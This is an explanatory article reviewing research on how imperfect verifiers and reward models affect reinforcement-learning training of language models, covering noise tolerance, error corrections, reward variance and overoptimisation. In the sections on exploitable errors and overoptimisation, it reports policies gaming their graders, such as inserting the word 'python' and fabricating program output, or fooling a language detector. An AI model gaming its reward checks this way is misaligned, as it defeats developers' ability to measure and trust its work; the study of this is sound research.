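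Let p be the share of answers that are wrong. Right answers get an average reward equal to the true-positive rate and wrong answers get the false-positive rate, so the gap between them is J. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), the gap becomes J/σ(p). The share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × [J / σ(p)] × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from averaging the update over right and wrong answers, and the other comes from converting a change in the network's output into a change in probability. Both vanish when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because there is then no contrast to learn from.

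Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. When J is above zero, the share falls towards zero. When J is zero, it has no tendency to change, and when J is below zero, it rises until every answer is wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is above zero, noise changes the speed of training but not the outcome.

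They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code while they corrupted the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

### Speed and outcome

Verifier errors affect training speed through σ(p) as well as J, and the change in σ(p) matters a great deal late in training. Rad and colleagues account only for J when they say that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a J = 0.5 verifier as with a perfect one, which amounts to dividing the time by J.

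Take a verifier that fails 20% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 suggests that training should take 1.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier. Solving the equation gives a different answer:

| Fall in the share of wrong answers | Time compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 1.7 times |
| From 10% to 1% | 3.9 times |

The slowdown grows because a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary once most answers are right, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and magnifies the few remaining failures. An imperfect verifier keeps marking some right answers wrong at random, which keeps the standard deviation high. By the time training with the perfect verifier has cut wrong answers to 1%, training with the imperfect one has cut them only to about 4%. With a fixed compute budget, the slower training can therefore end with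 a less accurate policy.

The equation also rests on strong assumptions. Errors must depend only on whether an answer is right, not on how the policy wrote it. The policy must already get the problem right occasionally, since GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The equation treats each prompt separately and ignores both the chance variation from sampling a small group and the KL penalty that many developers use. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that training with this penalty settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so more training may never close the gap.

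In experiments, J alone doesn't determine how well the trained policy performs, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, the code-writing policies of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. The choice of policy matters even more. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

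### Deliberately corrupted test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured tolerance in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward is the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passes, with a penalty for answers that lack a properly marked code block.

The main experiment reversed every test result for a whole group of answers with a fixed probability (the noise rate), using a new random draw each time the policy saw the problem. Evaluation always used the correct test results. Training without noise raised the average reward from 0.487 to about 0.890. Policies trained with noise rates of 5% to 20% finished within one percentage point of that. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped markedly from 40% upwards.

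A two-point loss is only about 5% of the improvement from training, so these policies tolerated the noise well. But the confidence intervals don't rule out larger losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and it excludes the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues say they are not claiming a general threshold.

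The effect of noise also depends on how success is measured. The chance that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81.4% with clean rewards to 75.6% at 40% noise, but the chance that at least one of 16 programs passed all three did not fall.

Reversing a whole group is a rather gentle form of corruption. If the noise rate is p, the advantages are correct with probability 1 − p and exactly reversed with probability p. Their average is

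average advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

At 30% noise, the average update is therefore still in the right direction but only 40% of its correct size, before accounting for GRPO's limits on update size. At 50% noise, the average update is zero, though the penalty for missing code blocks still gives the policy some training on format.

Other groupings do more damage at the same error rate. Plesner and colleagues compared four of them at 10% noise, with these final rewards:

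| Test results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

When errors affect only some of the answers, they scramble the ranking within the group instead of preserving or reversing it. For both models, the two groupings that kept answers together did better than the two that didn't. The exact differences are uncertain because most of these figures come from one or two training runs.

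Even errors that affect whole groups can have different effects at the same error rates. Suppose false negatives and false positives each affect 10% of groups, independently of each other. Both occur in 1% of groups, which reverses the advantages. Only one occurs in another 18%, which gives every answer the same reward and leaves nothing to learn from. The average update is 80% of its correct size, the same as if the advantages were reversed in 10% of groups and correct in the rest, but the updates have half the variance.

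The team also ran a small test on graduate-level science questions. The best reward was 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 with 30% noise, up from 0.540 before training. Each setting had only one run, and the training algorithm was different, so this is only weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond code.

Errors from actual models were more damaging. In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test. Clean training reached a peak reward of 0.900. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871, but the one with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached only 0.704. That policy peaked early and then got worse while the rewards from its verifier kept rising.

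Both verifiers correctly marked as passed more than 90% of the tests that the programs passed. The smaller one was less precise: a larger share of the passes it reported were wrong. But precision also depends on how good the policy's programs are, and each verifier graded a different policy. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap came from the verifiers' error rates and how much from the kinds of error they made.

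### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, one option is to correct the training signal instead of rejecting the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward of 0 or 1 with

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

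With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2, or 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. A wrong answer averages 0. The correction therefore recovers the true reward on average, but dividing by a small J magnifies random variation in the reward.

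Feeding these corrected rewards into GRPO would not change the update, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's subtraction and division undo both. Cai and colleagues instead pass the corrected values directly to the update as its weights.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives a passed answer a weight equal to that rate and a failed answer a weight of that rate minus one, so a 20% rate gives weights of 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, while wrong answers have an average weight of −J, or −0.7 in this example. Training lowers the probability of wrong answers, and that probability shifts to right answers. This version was less sensitive to mistaken estimates of the error rate.

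To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Across four policies, using this estimate with the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone, a useful but fairly small gain.

A further experiment casts doubt on the J = 0 boundary. The researchers made the false-negative rate depend on answer format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and kept the false-positive rate at 20%. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, and the theory predicts that training with a positive J improves accuracy. Uncorrected training instead lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

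One possible reason is that whether a reward was flipped depended on the problem and the text of the solution, so a wrong solution that passed once would pass whenever the policy repeated it. The corrections helped here even though their derivation assumes constant error rates.

The two corrections don't help with every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the answer key contained the policy's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. None of the studies they review tested either correction against false positives that a policy could learn to trigger.

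### Gains from random rewards

Some policies have improved with rewards that carried no information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 math competition.

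Researchers disagree about why this happened. One explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update can change an answer's probability, can favour habits the policy already has. One of Qwen's habits, reasoning in the style of computer code, helps with mathematics. Other researchers reply that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, which they also found in some models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the initial model.

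Contamination is another explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them before. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The evidence for contamination is strong for that model and benchmark, but contamination doesn't explain gains elsewhere, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is good enough. A developer can check by training the same policy with random rewards and seeing how much of the improvement remains. This matters for the whole literature on tolerance because, of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

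### Errors that a policy can exploit

Policy training can tolerate random reward errors because the policy can't cause them. A wrong answer that passes by luck will probably fail next time, so the errors largely cancel over many updates. But a systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a particular word, and the policy can learn to produce that feature.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and that 1% of wrong answers contain it. J is 0.99 before training. If the policy learns to put the phrase in every answer, the verifier passes everything and J falls to zero. A developer who tested the verifier only before training would have no reason to expect this drop.

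In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such failures on purpose. They trained small language models on sums with decimals, where they could check every answer exactly. Random errors only delayed learning, but when the verifier also passed any answer containing the word "python", performance collapsed. The policy learned to write something resembling a Python program and then make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct grading.

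With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy began its answers with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage of sampled answers containing the trigger when all the sampled answers are graded correctly. A trigger that was common at the start of training tended to cause collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded, because answers containing them seldom earned a reward for being right.

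A lower false-positive rate could produce a worse policy. One version of the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct number, whether too high or too low, and the policy's accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the accepted range to allow errors in only one direction. This reduced false positives at the start of training, but the policy did worse, probably because the verifier now consistently pushed it towards overestimates or underestimates.

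Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier marked every English answer wrong, almost no correct answers earned a reward at first, so J was close to zero. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo policy learned to fool the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. The policy could not work around a verifier that rejected every answer to some type of problem, and it could learn nothing from those problems.

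Using a correct verifier at one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at half of the steps.

Gupta and Joshi also report the closest thing to an experimental cutoff for verifiers. In one study, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. This may be a reasonable guide for similar judges and tasks, but it can't be a general rule, because Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse with a verifier that began with a very low false-positive rate.

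### From verifiers to preference-trained reward models

It is tempting to convert these results into a cutoff for pairwise accuracy. If a verifier grades one right and one wrong answer, and a coin flip settles ties, the chance that it ranks them correctly is

pairwise accuracy = (1 + J) / 2

A 30% rate for both kinds of error gives J = 0.4 and a pairwise accuracy of 70%. Plesner and colleagues' policy kept about 95% of its improvement at that noise rate. In the normal model, the same accuracy gives only 59% of the possible gain, so a reward model with 70% accuracy is not always nearly as good as a perfect one.

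Much of the difference may come from whether the errors are redrawn each time the policy returns to a problem. Plesner and colleagues did redraw them, so training could average them out. In the normal model, averaging k independent scores for each answer divides the variance of the noise by k. With ten scores per answer, a reward model that has 70% accuracy on single scores would obtain 92% of the perfect model's gain, up from 59% with one score.

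A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't reduce the error. This holds even if the error came from random mistakes in the human labels, because training turns them into fixed errors in the network. Policy training can still average out errors across different answers, but only to the extent that those errors are unrelated. If the reward model scores every long answer too highly, training on more answers won't remove the bias.

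The size of an error also matters more with a reward model than with a verifier. A verifier that passes a wrong answer gives it a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, but a scalar reward model can score a bad answer above every good one. Training then favors the bad answer. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of such an error, and a test set may not contain the answers that trigger it.

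## Why can two reward models with the same accuracy produce different policies?

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, but not which answers it misjudges or how far apart its scores are. One badly overrated answer can harm the policy more than many mistakes among mediocre ones, and the policy may learn very slowly if the reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in these ways on the same test pairs, even before the policy has begun to change.

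### Ten answers and nine mistakes

Suppose that a prompt has ten possible answers, numbered from 1 (the best) to 10 (the worst). They form 45 pairs. Two reward models rank them like this:

| | Ranking, highest score first | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 6, 5, 4, 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 | 80% |

Model 1 makes six mistakes by reversing a block of four answers and three more by reversing a separate block of three. Model 2 ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst answer first. Choosing the top-scored answer gives the best answer under Model 1 and the worst under Model 2. Policy training without a KL penalty would tend towards the same two answers.

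The damage depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose the developer draws some of the ten answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers drawn | Model 1 picks the best of them | Model 2 picks the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% of the time | 80% of the time |
| 5 | 92% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

When two answers are drawn, picking the one with the higher score is the same task as the accuracy test, so the two models do equally well. When more are drawn, Model 2 fails whenever answer 10 is among them, while Model 1's mistakes matter only when none of the top three answers is drawn.

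*Chasing the Tail* (2025) claims that a trained policy's performance depends more on how faithful the reward model is among high-quality answers than on its average error over all answers. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the most predictive test pairs for PPO included one of the best answers. But a test with only good answers would miss Model 2's fault, because Model 2 ranks answers 1 to 9 perfectly. A developer also needs human labels on the answers that the reward model scores highest, whether or not they are good. Those labels would reveal the difference between the two models, because Model 1 is right on all nine pairs that contain its own top-scored answer, while Model 2 is wrong on all nine that contain its own.

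### Reward variance

The distance between scores is the subject of work by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure it by the reward variance, which for one prompt is

reward variance = average of [r(answer) − average r]²

where both averages are over the answers that the policy gives. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy uses only the sign of that gap.

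Low variance in the scores makes learning slow because policy training raises the average score by moving probability from some answers to others. If all the likely answers have almost the same score, doing this hardly changes the average, so the gradient is small.

The mathematics is easiest for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Leaving out the KL penalty, the slope of the average score with respect to one answer's number is

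slope = π(answer) × [r(answer) − average r]

An answer therefore affects training only if it is reasonably likely and its score is well away from the average. An answer with a very high score contributes almost nothing if the policy almost never gives it. The sum of the squares of these slopes is at most the reward variance, so if the variance is 0.0001, the overall slope is at most 0.01.

A similar result holds for language models, even though they share parameters between answers. Razin's earlier paper, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, including under PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve this problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute very little compared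 with the others.

### The bound on training time

A small slope at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the slope could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. From this they derive a minimum time for raising the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

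The variance is averaged over the training prompts, using the initial policy's answers. The lower bound on training time applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. This minimum time scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies it by ten. For tabular policies the power is −1/2, and the same cut multiplies the minimum by about 32.

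This is only a lower bound on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. It is also too loose to predict how long a real run will take, because the full formula divides by eight times the square of the maximum answer length, which is more than two million for 512-token answers. The formula also divides by the square of a term for how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. A large increase in that sensitivity during training could in theory make up for low variance, though Razin and colleagues take their experiments as evidence that it doesn't.

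### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy does not determine the variance of its rewards, so a policy can improve more slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues prove this for tabular policies by constructing a reward model of each kind.

The slow model gives every answer a score between 0 and 1/T, in the right order. The variance of its scores is at most 1/T², and the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The fast model gives one good answer a score of 1 and the others scores near 0, in the wrong order. In the ten-answer example, such a model could put answer 1 first and reverse the other nine. It would rank only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 20%, but training would still move the policy towards the best answer. The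 time this takes is at most proportional to one divided by that answer's initial probability, so the policy has to give that answer occasionally at the start.

Multiplying every score by T would spread the slow model's scores out again. But a perfectly accurate model can also have low variance while using the full range of scores, if its high scores go to answers that the initial policy almost never gives. Rescaling also may not help in practice, because the training algorithm estimates the slope from a sample of answers. When the true slope is close to zero, the estimate may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards magnifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards didn't change their results.

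The theorem's general version covers almost any two accuracies, so at nearly every accuracy level, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly. It therefore doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. It also concerns the time needed for a fixed improvement, not the quality of the policy after unlimited training. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, so the problem doesn't arise there.

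### The best reward model depends on the initial policy

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose that answers A and B are both very good. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If the initial policy gives A 20% of the time and B 0.01% of the time, the reward variances are:

| Reward model | Probability of its favoured answer | Reward variance |
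|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 20% | 0.64 |
| Favours B | 0.01% | 0.0004 |

This policy will learn much faster from the first reward model, while a policy with the two probabilities swapped will learn much faster from the second. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the two policies start with the same average true reward, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues, who cite the variance result, saw worse PPO results when the policy and reward model came from different model families.

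### Six reward models for Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the gold standard. Five of the reward models were learned, and they differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose training pairs came from the initial policy. For the other prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models. A sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM with the scores for half of the prompts multiplied by 0.001, which gave it low variance but kept its accuracy perfect because every ranking stayed the same.

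They put all the reward models on a common scale by sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't learn from because its answers don't affect which prompts it gets.

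| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model raised it more than the gold model, which has a lower variance than any of the five learned models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models than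 under the gold model, and sometimes fell.

These results support the theorem, but most of the support comes from the artificial reward model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The artificial model separates the two, but it is an extreme case because it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from on half of the prompts.

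Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several changes. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each measure with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The combined measure averages variance and accuracy, with accuracy computed over both kinds of answers.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
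| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone predicted the true reward well only in the first experiment, while the combined measure did so in three of the four. In the last experiment, the five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, too similar for variance to predict much. Each correlation is also based on only six reward models, and one of them, the artificial model, lowers the correlations for accuracy.

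Variance correlated more strongly with the gain in the reward model's own score, at 0.66 to 0.98. Part of this correlation is built into the measurement, because if the scores for a prompt hardly differ, the policy's average score for that prompt can't rise much, however well the policy learns. The correlations with the true reward are therefore the better test.

### Public reward models with equal accuracy

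Razin and colleagues also trained six policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against four public reward models with up to 8 billion. The lower rows show the gain in true reward:

| | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 80.2% | 83.8% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
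| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the theory predicts, although some gaps are within the variation between runs. The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers was best for only one of six policies.

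The two Gemma reward models differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points on UltraFeedback answers, but training Pythia-2.8B with the first produced a gain about 50% larger. The difference is explained by their accuracy on the policy's own answers, which was 72.0% for the first and 64.3% for the second. Variance doesn't explain it, because the second model had the higher variance.

Some reward models also had the same accuracy on the policy's own answers. For Pythia-1B, both GRM models had an accuracy of 70.0%, and the one with the lower variance (0.405 against 0.528) gave the larger gain. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, GRM-Llama and RM-Tulu both had an accuracy of 73.7%, and the one with the higher variance (0.600 against 0.562) gave the larger gain. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but they suggest that when ordinary reward models have equal accuracy and fairly close variances, variance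 only weakly predicts which will give the larger gain.

### Slow learning and wrong learning

Low variance in a reward model's scores slows learning, but a high-variance model can still train the policy toward the wrong answers if its accuracy is low. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for all six policies, and in every case its score rose more during training than any other reward model's did. It also had the lowest accuracy on every policy's own answers. Training Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma raised RM-Gemma's score by 0.583 and the true reward by 0.094. Training it with GRM-Llama raised GRM-Llama's score by only 0.288 but the true reward by 0.167.

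A developer can partly compensate for slow learning by training for longer, but this doesn't correct a misleading reward model and can make the policy worse. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. Variance therefore matters most when training is short, and accuracy matters more as training goes on.

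Variance is therefore a useful second check after an accuracy cutoff, but a poor replacement for the cutoff. The developer can measure it without human labels by sampling answers from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. Razin and colleagues don't propose a minimum variance, and their figures wouldn't support one, because the variances depend on the policy and on how they normalised the scores.

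### How normalisation changes the picture

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so the variances of two reward models are comparable only after normalisation. The kind of normalisation also matters. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) distinguishes dividing by one standard deviation shared across prompts from dividing by a separate one for each prompt, as GRPO does. Razin and colleagues used a shared standard deviation in their main experiments, which keeps the differences in variance between prompts.

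They also divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, which gives every reward model the same average variance during training. With Pythia-1B, the correlation between the original variance measure and the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while the correlation between accuracy on the policy's answers and that gain rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With six reward models, these changes could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if equalising the variances removed part of their effect.

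GRPO's division seems to remove the problem by giving every prompt's group of answers the same spread, but this treats small and large reward differences alike. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups of answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In a diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

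The division also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in its scores. If those for another have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise makes up half, yet GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers with a preference-trained reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

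Random variation from sampling the answers causes a related problem. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a floor that, all else equal, is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of answers sampled. A prompt with a tenth of the variance therefore needs ten times as many answers to reach the same floor.

Dropping the division isn't always safe. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, and average accuracy on the tool-calling tasks was slightly lower (29.3% compared with 30.2%).

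The choice of reward model still mattered under GRPO in Razin and colleagues' tests. Training Pythia-1B with GRM-Gemma raised the true reward by 0.131, while training it with GRM-Llama raised it by only 0.067, although the two reward models were equally accurate on the policy's answers and GRM-Llama had the higher variance.

### Attempts to use the variance result

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, adjust the rewards directly. For each group of answers, their algorithm finds the new rewards with the largest possible variance, subject to three conditions: the average stays the same, no answer overtakes another, and every reward stays within fixed limits. The solution always has at most three distinct values. For four equally likely answers and limits of 0 and 1, it works out like this:

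| | Best-scored | Second | Third | Worst-scored | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.035 |
| Adjusted rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 |

Pythia was trained with GRPO against each of the two GRM reward models, four times with the adjustment and four times without. The adjusted runs reached a higher true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, after the same number of steps, and the adjustment added almost no computing time.

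Yang and colleagues see this as practical support for the variance theorem, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation after the adjustment, which cancels any simple increase in spread. The benefit must therefore come at least partly from the new pattern of rewards. A comparison using a method without that division would test the theorem more cleanly. The adjustment also makes the best two answers in the example tie, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the first to the second. That could matter late in training, when most answers are good and the policy has to learn from small differences between them.

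Other researchers leave the rewards unchanged and choose prompts with high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025), which applies this to models that reason about images and text, proves a counterpart to the time bound for the REINFORCE algorithm, showing that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is measured by the training reward, so the result does not protect against an inaccurate reward model. Earlier methods of this kind mostly relied on right-or-wrong rewards. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to instruction-following tasks without checkable answers by adapting the prompts to the policy so that graded scores from a written rubric still differ between its answers.

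## Why can a reward model that met the cutoff fail later in policy training?

An accuracy test uses answers that people labelled before policy training, but training changes the answers the policy gives. The policy increasingly gives the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to meet the cutoff and still score much of the policy's later output wrongly. The main remedies all involve rechecking the reward model during training.

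### How optimisation changes the test

Suppose 1% of the initial policy's answers have a feature that makes the reward model score them above all the others, although they are actually worse. The reward model ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly 75% of the time. In a test of 1,000 pairs from the initial policy, about 20 contain one overrated answer and one ordinary one. The reward model gets all 20 wrong, but this only lowers its accuracy to 73.5%, so it passes a 70% cutoff.

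Now the developer optimises with best-of-n sampling. An overrated answer wins whenever at least one turns up among the n draws, so the share of selected answers that are overrated is

overrated share = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the reward model stays right on 75% of ordinary pairs and is at chance on pairs of overrated answers, its accuracy on the selected answers falls quickly:

| Answers drawn (n) | Overrated share | Accuracy on pairs of selected answers |
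|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 69.3% |
| 16 | 15% | 55.5% |
| 64 | 47% | 32.0% |

The reward model still ranks every pair exactly as it did before. Only the mix of pairs has changed. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, from one batch of answers to the next. It can also go further than best-of-n, by making answers common that the initial policy almost never gave and that the test pairs almost certainly missed. (Random noise does little harm by comparison, because the policy can't learn to produce it.)

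Even unlimited labels on the initial policy's answers wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that if a network can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the initial policy's answers. A different approximation would usually be best for later answers.

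### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

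The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With best-of-10, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked a description of a tornado. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score dropped to −0.34. The decline is smooth only when averaged over many questions. For this one, the best-of-30,000 answer had a higher gold score than the sponge.

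For those averages, Gao and colleagues found two formulas that fitted well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger α means a steeper early gain, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors offset that gain sooner. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

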